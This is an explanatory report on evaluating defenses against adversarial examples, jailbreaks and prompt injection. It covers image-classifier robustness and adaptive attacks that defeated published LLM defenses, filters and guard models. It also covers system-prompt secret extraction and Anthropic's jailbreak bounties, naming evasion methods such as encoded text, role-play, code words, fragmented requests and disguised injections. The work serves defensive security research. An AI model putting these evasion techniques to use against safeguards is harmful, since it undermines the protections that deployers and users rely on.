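Defenders can also obfuscate a gradient by accident. The last step of another defense was to take the exponential of each score and then the logarithm, which mathematically returns the same score. Rounding the intermediate values made the gradients unstable, and removing the exponential and logarithm broke the defense.

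### Adversarial training

The two defenses that kept their reported accuracy in 2018 both used adversarial training, which trains the model on pictures altered to fool it in order to approximate the min-max objective described earlier. The better-known version, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031, or about 8/255. A related method kept 15% against changes half that size, close to the 16% originally reported.

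Adversarial training probably survived because it doesn't hide the gradient. Attacks on Madry's model succeed on about half the pictures, but stronger searches do not succeed much more often than those in the original paper. The method also makes an adaptive attack part of every repair, because the developer attacks the new model after each adjustment instead of reusing pictures that fooled the old one. The attacker's permitted changes also stay the same throughout, whereas a spammer can invent a new format.

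The result of combining a defense with adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. The thermometer encoding model was trained against an attack that missed many of its weaknesses, and it ended up with 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several defenses combined with adversarial training. The added defense had weakened the training attack, so the combination was less robust than adversarial training alone.

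Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, trained two kinds of network on pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at two limits on the attacker:

| Network | Limit in training and testing | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under a PGD attack |
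|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 2/255 | 82.9% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 4/255 | 78.1% | 50.9% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 2/255 | 71.6% | 42.3% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 65.0% | 27.2% |

Doubling the limit lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.8 percentage points for one network and 6.6 for the other. Adversarial training probably lowers ordinary accuracy by more than this in total, since the table doesn't include networks trained without it.

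Whether a defense is worth the accuracy it loses on ordinary pictures depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an undefended model classifies 95% of ordinary pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones, while a defended model classifies 85% of ordinary pictures and 50% of attacked ones correctly. The defended model makes fewer errors overall only if more than one picture in six is an attack. A deployer might still prefer it when attacks are rarer if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

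Training also takes longer because the developer has to run an attack on every batch. Popovic and colleagues used only 100 ImageNet classes in their main experiment to save computation.

### A standard test and a public leaderboard

Comparing defenses is difficult when every team chooses its own attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The other two are FAB, which looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and can therefore succeed when gradients are misleading.

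AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts the picture as correctly classified only if all four fail. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 pictures, with no overlap. The model is right on 60 pictures under either attack alone, but on only 20 when both are counted. Croce and Hein found that a single attack might fail badly on a particular model, but at least one of the four always worked well.

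The leaderboard *RobustBench* uses AutoAttack to rank more than 120 models. Its organizers note that in a large study, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of almost all the defenses below the originally published figures. On CIFAR-10, with changes to the image limited to 8/255, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an independent listing, gives 71.1% as the highest robust accuracy, for a model from 2023. An attacker allowed to make nearly invisible changes can therefore still defeat that model on more than a quarter of the pictures. The listing covers only three models, so the best current result may be higher. The rise from 47% in 2018 shows that steady improvement is possible when developers keep the same limit and a demanding test.

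AutoAttack runs a new search against each model, so it is much stronger than a static test. But it always uses the same four methods, so a developer could, deliberately or not, build a defense that works only against them. The organizers of *RobustBench* therefore invite researchers to submit adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack gives a warning that its estimate of a model's robust accuracy may be too high.

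Defenses that worked poorly on small images have also reappeared in new settings. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests ways of cleaning the images that AI agents see when they browse web shops. One is JPEG compression, which the 2018 team had already defeated for classifiers. With it, an agent was right on 40.0% of the attacked pages when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but only 8.3% when the attacker took it into account. With random noise as the defense, the agent's accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used about 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

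### A checklist that misleads

The 2018 team listed five signs that a defense may be hiding its gradients:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without access to the model work better than attacks with full access.
- Attacks fail on some pictures even when the attacker may change them without limit.
- Random changes succeed where gradient descent fails.
- Raising the limit on changes doesn't make attacks more successful.

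Each sign points to a faulty search. For example, an attacker with no limit on changes to the image could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so an attack that still fails isn't working properly. The team warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues found that researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defense was robust.

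Popovic and colleagues tested this with Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In a ResNet-50 experiment with perturbations limited to 4/255, adding noise to the network's weights appeared to raise robust accuracy from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attacker averaged the gradient over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, about 6 points below the same network without noise. They recommend adding the averaging attack to the checklist, but warn that the checklist may still miss some cases.

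A checklist is still useful because any sign on it that appears means the attack needs more work. Even if none appears, researchers have to design the best attack they can, preferably with help from people who would like to see the defense fail.

### Which defenses get re-tested

The failure rates in these three studies are not estimates for all defenses. For their *AutoAdvExBench* preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might propose a defense against adversarial examples. They count more than thirty published defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652, though some of those papers don't really propose defenses. Most of the rest have no published re-evaluation.

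The selection could make defenses look weaker or stronger than they typically are. Researchers may prefer to attack defenses that look weak, and they are less likely to publish failed attacks. But breaking a single defense rarely counts as a research contribution, so some successful attacks may never be published. Defenses at top conferences have also passed peer review and may be better than average.

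The three studies limited this problem in different ways. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers on detection, and the 2018 team examined every qualifying defense at one conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and reported on all of them, whatever the result. The 2018 and 2020 failures are therefore good evidence that peer review and the authors' own tests often missed serious weaknesses. They are weaker evidence about defenses with mathematical proofs, which the 2018 team left out, and about commercial systems whose workings are secret.

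Outdated or missing code also limits re-testing. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 distinct defenses with public code among the 1,652 papers, but got only 46 to run after a few hours' work on each. Most failures came from outdated software or missing instructions. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten defenses they studied because those seven had no public code.

### AI systems that break defenses

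In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each needs tuning to its defense. Nasr and colleagues explain that the best approach to attacking image defenses was for a person to write an attack program and let a computer run it. The published version of the benchmark, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), measures whether language model agents can write the attack program instead.

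The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from research papers, and 24 that Google had rewritten as clear exercises for students. In the preprint, a model broke a defense if it cut accuracy to less than half the level on unaltered pictures. The figures below come from the published version:

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Research defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
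| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Thirty-seven percent of the 51 is about 19. The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many research defenses, so results on tidy code are a poor guide to results on real code.

An agent can fail to break a defense for reasons unrelated to the defense's strength. In the preprint, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in an early version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. A successful attack isn't conclusive either, since the team may have run some defenses with poor settings. Some of the defenses also had published attacks that the models could have seen in training, but giving a model the attack paper didn't noticeably improve its results.

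The attempts in the preprint cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so authors can afford to run one before publication. In research on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised attack methods that beat more than 30 existing ones, and recommends this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defense.

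## Attacks on published defenses for language models

The gradients that guide attacks on image classifiers help much less with text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. Automated attacks on language models are therefore slower and less reliable than PGD, and many developers have gone back to testing defenses on fixed lists of known jailbreaks and prompt injections. Others run a standard attack program without adapting it to the defense.

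Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that these habits made testing worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier. In October 2025 they published adaptive attacks on twelve recent defenses. Most of the defenses had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

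### A loop of trial and feedback

All the attacks follow the same loop:

1. **Propose.** The attacker writes several candidate texts.
2. **Score.** The attacker tries each one on the defended system and rates how close it came to the goal.
3. **Select.** The attacker keeps the most promising candidates.
4. **Update.** The attacker uses the results to change how the next candidates are written, and returns to step 1.

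The team ran this loop with four types of attacker. A gradient-based attacker uses the model's gradients to choose which words to swap. It needs access to the model's internals, and the team considers current versions of it unreliable, so they used it against only one defense.

A reinforcement-learning attacker is a language model that learns to write attacks. In each session it makes five attempts, and after each one it sees the defended system's answer and a score. Training then adjusts its parameters so that its attacks score higher.

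A search-based attacker keeps a pool of past attempts. At each step, a language model reads some of them, along with their results, and writes new variants. Another model rates each result from 1 to 10. If results were marked only as success or failure, the search couldn't tell which failures came closest and would be little better than guessing. The team allowed up to 800 queries (tries against the defended system) per case.

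The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text, but they didn't know which defense, if any, was in place.

### Why each group of defenses failed

Prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, and Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. The search-based attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. RPO adds wording optimized to prevent harmful answers. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and the gradient-based attack 96% of the time. Emphasizing the user's task doesn't help much when the planted text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. The attacks that worked against these defenses were the same kinds that worked on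 undefended models.

Other developers train the model on examples of attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded in every test case against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defense against injections. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for injections, and the search raised it to 96%. The training examples came from known attacks, and the models didn't learn to resist new ones, such as text that imitates instructions from the system's operator. Adversarial training on images avoided this problem by generating new attacks throughout training.

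Filters are separate models that check text before or after the main model processes it. The search had a success rate of about 90% or more against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes. A filter without access to the user's request can't distinguish these from real notes, and a stricter filter would also block real notes.

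Secret-knowledge defenses rely on a hidden check. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats a failure as a sign that the input contains instructions. The reinforcement-learning attack passed this check and still redirected the model to another task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model. The attack redefined what the model's assignment meant instead of telling the model to abandon it.

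MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the planted text probably caused it. On the open model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, because some texts happened to trigger the action only in the real run. Success rose to 95% when the attacker knew the method and could search for texts that made the agent act differently in the two runs.

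### What the defenses added to one model

Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as handling email and booking travel while some of the material it reads contains planted instructions. The table gives the results for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its attack figures come from 80 cases.

| Defense | Static attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
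|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The static results depend heavily on the underlying model. With Spotlighting, the static attack succeeds 28% of the time on Gemini and 1% on MetaSecAlign's model. But it succeeds only 5% of the time on MetaSecAlign's model without Spotlighting, so most of the apparent protection comes from that model's training. On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, even with no defense, while the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A useless defense tested on GPT-5 Mini with the static attack would therefore appear to block every attack.

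PIGuard resisted attacks best but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that interferes with so much ordinary work also stops some attacks, so it is unclear how much protection would remain if its developers tuned it to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

Some defenses worked better on particular models than the table suggests. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard cut it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates, for example by allowing several searches to run in parallel, but they didn't test this.

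### People and automated search

Contest participants and the automated search attacked the same defense on the same model in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, and at least one participant succeeded in every one.

This comparison favors the humans because up to several hundred people tried each scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% of them and the other two did worse than the search.

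The success rate per submission was much lower. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. Participants still found 69 successful injections against MELON across the models in the contest. Success per submission is also an unreliable measure of a defense, because participants differed in skill and some submitted the same text repeatedly. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the team added PromptGuard, though the filter probably didn't help the attackers.

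### What the twelve results leave open

Nasr and colleagues deliberately didn't limit the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They argue that a defense isn't secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. A company protecting itself against casual fraud may still benefit from such a defense. Judging by query counts, which measure effort only partially, most defenses seem to have added little difficulty for the attacker. Even PIGuard raised the median only from 13 queries to 46, although this median excludes failed searches.

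The search also had more feedback than many real attackers would. Against the filters, for example, it received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who plants text in an email may never learn what the recipient's agent did with it, though an attacker who can buy the same product can practice on it.

The defenses can't be ranked by these success rates, because the team used different benchmarks and attackers for different defenses. The team wanted to find out whether the original claims held, and one successful attack method was enough for that.

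### Earlier attacks on eight injection defenses

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern before Nasr's team did. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, they tested eight defenses on agents built on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, using 100 cases in which a planted instruction tried to make the agent do something harmful or steal data. Without any defense, 56% of the attacks succeeded on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The best defense cut the Vicuna agent's rate to 12%. After they adapted their attacks, more than half succeeded against every defense on both agents.

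One of the eight was a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable. Optimized attacks often look like gibberish, and the filter caught 65% of them. When the team also optimized for natural-looking text, the filter caught 1%. The team's comparison of adapted and unadapted attacks shows how much the adaptation itself contributed:

| Defense | Agent | Optimized attack, not adapted | Optimized attack, adapted |
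|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing the untrusted text | Llama | 8% | 54% |

The attack the team built for a particular defense was usually the most successful one against it. Reusing an attack that broke a different defense is therefore a weak test, as it was for image classifiers.

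Zhan's attacker had full access to the models and the defenses, which an attacker on a commercial system wouldn't have. The study also didn't test combinations of defenses or measure how much the defenses interfered with normal use.

### An output filter that never leaked

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report a defense that survived their attacks. They placed three secrets, including a login token, in the instructions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and had an automated attacker try to extract them. The attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. The researchers tested nine configurations in more than 20,000 attacks.

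Five defenses gave way in the long runs:

| Defense | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Checking the user's message for attacks | 39 |
| Telling the model never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Marking the user's message as data | 84 |
| Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Placing security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |

Both configurations that never leaked included an output filter, ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the chatbot's instructions. The researchers ran each configuration three times for 500 rounds and reported a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

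An output filter has advantages here. It only compares strings, so an attacker's message can't change its rules, and it needs a short list of secrets rather than a list of all the ways to ask for them. But Deep and colleagues also judged success by looking for exact matches with the chatbot's instructions, so their test could detect almost none of the leaks that the filter misses. For example, if the chatbot revealed a numerical code by writing the digits out as words, neither the filter nor the scorer would detect it. They acknowledge that reworded or encoded secrets get past both, and suggest adding a check on meaning.

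Their conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke also needs qualifying. When they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30. No leak contained a whole secret, so the combination did much better than any of its parts. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

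This kind of output filter works only when the developer can list what it must block. A bank can list its passwords, but nobody can list every harmful answer a chatbot might give or every payment an agent shouldn't make. For passwords, Deep and colleagues recommend the simpler solution of keeping them out of the model's instructions and letting a separate program use them.

### A guard model that passed its own adaptive test

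PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model as a guard that looks for planted instructions in incoming material and deletes any it finds before the agent sees the rest. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *PromptArmor* that, with GPT-4.1 as the guard, the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to zero, and the guard wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean material.

They also ran an adaptive test with AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and improves them based on how often they succeed. They used it to optimize templates against agents protected by PromptArmor and kept the best five, which succeeded in 0.34% of cases with PromptArmor and 37% without it.

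The 37% suggests that the search was going badly, since AgentVigil's best templates succeeded 70% of the time when it optimized them against undefended agents. The templates it found while working against PromptArmor were weaker even when there was no guard to pass. AgentVigil learns from successful attempts, so it learns little when almost every attempt fails. The search by Nasr and colleagues also rated failed attempts, and it tailored its text to each case instead of looking for templates that work across many cases. Nasr and colleagues didn't attack PromptArmor, but they cite it as an example of a defense whose developers used a general attack method without redesigning it for the defense.

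PromptArmor may still be stronger than the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. Those were mostly small classifiers, while PromptArmor's guard is a large model that can compare a planted instruction with the user's request. In tests with the open Qwen3 models, larger guards did much better than the smallest one. Settling this would require a strong independent attack on PromptArmor.

PromptArmor also did fairly well on new attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) wrote new injection cases with combinations of properties that existing benchmarks cover poorly. On selected older cases, no attack succeeded even against an undefended agent, because the underlying model was recent. On the new cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defense and 7.5% with PromptArmor, and the agent with PromptArmor kept a utility score of 90%. With MELON, 20% succeeded, slightly more than without a defense.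 All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, with seven successes against the undefended agent and three against PromptArmor. The attacks were not adaptive, since nobody tuned them to a particular defense.

### Restricting what an agent can do

Every defense on AgentDojo discussed so far tries to recognize attacks or persuade the model to ignore them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with an older problem in databases. Programs used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type a command of their own. Programs solved this by fixing the command's structure before inserting the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at detecting malicious text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions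 from data, so researchers enforce the separation outside the model.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the address of a contractor in a shared document and email her the schedule. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

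1. A "privileged" language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan: open the document, extract the address, send the schedule to it.
2. A "quarantined" language model reads the document and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. An ordinary program carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the program checks a policy. If the policy allows mail only to addresses in the user's contacts, and someone has planted a different address in the document, the program blocks the email.

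Even if the planted text completely fools the quarantined model, it can't add a step to the plan. This protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text, so it is stronger than a filter's. It still requires correct policies and labels. In this example, if the policy let the agent send mail to any address, the schedule could go to the attacker. The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not the truth of its reports, so a planted sentence could still make a summary wrong.

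*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which discusses using CaMeL in companies, compares it with sandboxing, where the operator limits which computer functions the agent can use. If a sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can prevent this because it checks where the data in the message came from. The paper also notes that CaMeL's use of Python makes it harder to prove strong guarantees about how information flows.

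### What the restrictions cost

According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. The defended agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens, the small units of text that determine the cost of running a model.

The loss of utility can be much larger. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success, 2.5%, but a utility score of only 27.5%. Writing a plan in advance, as CaMeL does, works for a request such as "send the schedule to the contractor". It doesn't work for "do whatever my manager's email asks", because the agent has to read the email before anyone can write the plan, and the design prevents the agent from following instructions in an email. Shi and colleagues tested a simpler restriction, Tool Filter, which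 limits the tools the agent can use. It cut attack success from 54.5% to 0.8%, but the share of tasks the agent completed correctly under attack also fell, from 64% to 19%.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios, where the agent's plan didn't depend on what it read. They recommend testing such systems on tasks where the plan does depend on what the agent reads. A high security score on tasks where it doesn't fails to show how a system would perform on the work users most need an agent to do.

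### How the restrictions have fared under attack

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested these systems mainly on static benchmarks, as they did with the defenses that later broke. They ran a small adaptive test of Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do, using an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average success rate of the standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

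The adaptive attack did no better than the standard ones, but the team wrote it by hand from a single template and didn't try optimizing it automatically. A small model may also fail to carry out an attack that a more capable one would complete. The team, which works for a small security company, says the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than filters but doesn't establish it.

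The weak points of these systems are the parts that their rules depend on. Progent can use a language model to write its rules, and its developers have tested attacks on that model. Users may paste in a stranger's text, which the system then treats as the user's own request. Microsoft's FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and its deployed form treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels, in which information leaks through something the rules don't track. For example, an outsider might learn a secret from whether the agent takes a harmless action, even if the secret never appears in a message.

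### How to test a defense for a language model

Some developers still rely on static tests. Shavit (2026) reports in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* that a detector caught 92.5% to 98% of attacks made with an existing method, but acknowledges that the test didn't include attackers who optimize against the detector. Such attackers can defeat a detector that does well on other attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) reports that one of his detectors caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of the ones he then designed around its scoring method.

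An adaptive attack also has to target the whole system. Munirathinam designed a different attack that reduced another detector's detection rate from 100% to zero, but his full set of detectors still caught all 20 of those attacks. This is some evidence for combining defenses, though the attack was adapted only to that one detector and was a static test of the others. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

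The length of a test can also change its result. The last of Deep's defenses to fail had only one minor leak in its first 250 attacks and revealed no secrets until round 277. In most of Deep's runs, leaks stayed near zero for a long time and then became severe in a single round. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel also did badly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly improved them. A tester who stops during this early period will overestimate the defense, so a report should include the number of attempts and whether the attacker was still improving at the end.

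To measure what a defense adds, evaluators need to run the same optimized attack, with the same effort, against the system with and without the defense. In Zhan's study, the attack success rate on the Llama agent went from 9% without a defense to over 50% with a defense and an adaptive attack. The rate rose because the attack on the undefended agent was much weaker, not because the defenses weakened the agent. The comparison should also count the ordinary tasks that the defense prevents.

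People need to check the verdicts of automated judges. In the tests of StruQ, the attacker discovered that repeating a phrase many times raised its score, because language models tend to echo repeated text. This didn't meaningfully break the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Automated judges can also miss successful attacks, as when Deep's scorer couldn't detect reworded leaks.

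Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies also hire human attackers and tell them exactly which defenses are in place. They advise academic researchers to spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, because its designers often know best where it is weak. They also advise researchers to publish the defense in a form that others can easily try to break.

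## Attack effort and user records for deployed chatbots and agents

Nasr and colleagues set no limit on their attackers' computing power and broke most of the twelve language-model defenses they tested. A company that runs a public chatbot also needs to know how much work a successful attack takes, because that determines who can carry one out. If a jailbreak takes an expert a week, most people who want to misuse the chatbot can't make one, though they can copy one that someone else publishes.

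### Filters trained from written rules

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published estimates of the hours people spent attacking its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters aim to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer nearly every harmful request in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains that the filters target these jailbreaks because an untrained person who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and can't tell which are wrong, so one answer is of little use.

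The filters work as follows:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and forbidden content. For example, explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted content, and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. A language model writes example questions and answers for each category. Automated steps then translate and reword them, and recast some as known jailbreaks.
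3. The developer trains two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's message. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and stops it once a harm score passes a threshold.

The developer can cover a new kind of harm by adding a rule and generating new examples, without waiting for real attacks.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programs for finding security flaws, to attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, 183 people took an active part over two months. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and nobody got more than six answers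 with detail similar to the unguarded model's.

The team's headline figure of over 3,000 hours is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One report seemed at first to describe a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a bug in the software around the output filter. The bug let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had correctly raised an alarm.

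The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the team built a lighter version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. Guarding the model raised the refusal rate on ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. The rise in refusals amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, so it could be due to chance. But the two months of human attacks tested the prototype, not the lighter version.

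### A week of public attacks

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a near-universal one that needed parts of the last answer supplied in advance. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total. The most successful methods included encoded text, role-play, harmless code words for dangerous substances, and prompt injection.

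Four successes in 3,700 hours is about 925 hours per success. This probably overstates the work a skilled attacker needs, because the total includes the hours of everyone who failed. The contest was also easier than real misuse. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that kept setting off alarms and retrain the filters on what it found. Real attackers, however, can continue for longer than a week.

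### Repairing the filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing exposed a weakness in checking the question and the answer separately. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, so the input filter didn't detect it. Others got the model to answer in metaphors or code words, which the output filter didn't recognize as harmful because it checked the answer without the question.

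Such disguises also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of these attacks. The gap between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model even less.

The repair was a filter that reads the answer together with the question. It used 50% more computing than the old pair of filters, so the team looked for ways to reduce that. The final version first applies a "linear probe", a weighted sum of numbers that the chatbot computes internally as it writes. The probe takes almost no computing and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger filter, and the system combines the two scores. Because an alarm from the probe only prompts a second check, the team can make the probe sensitive without refusing many harmless requests.

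The probe and the larger filter also make fairly different mistakes, so fooling both is harder than fooling one of them. Ball and colleagues argued that filters without access to a model's internal workings can't guarantee safety. The probe has that access, but nobody has proved that this is enough to guarantee safety.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

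| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same, with a cheap first check | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

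The savings in computing are large, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the final version had the same true vulnerability rate as the previous version, testers would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the old pair, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the Claude models the filters guarded and in the bounty's payments and questions.

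Bounty participants found four universal jailbreaks for the old pair, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found one for the first repaired version, which took 100 hours, and none for the second. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the second version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty result therefore depended partly on who took part. That could also be part of the reason nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours.

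### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of several developers. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says it has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. Between two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours.

Part of this jump comes from the kind of work involved, since the 10 minutes covered finding and applying a published attack, while the 7 hours went into inventing a new one. The first system might also have taken hours to break if nobody had published an attack on it.

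Biological misuse is one of the best-defended topics. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Their users can easily undo the training that makes a model refuse and switch off any separate filter, and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

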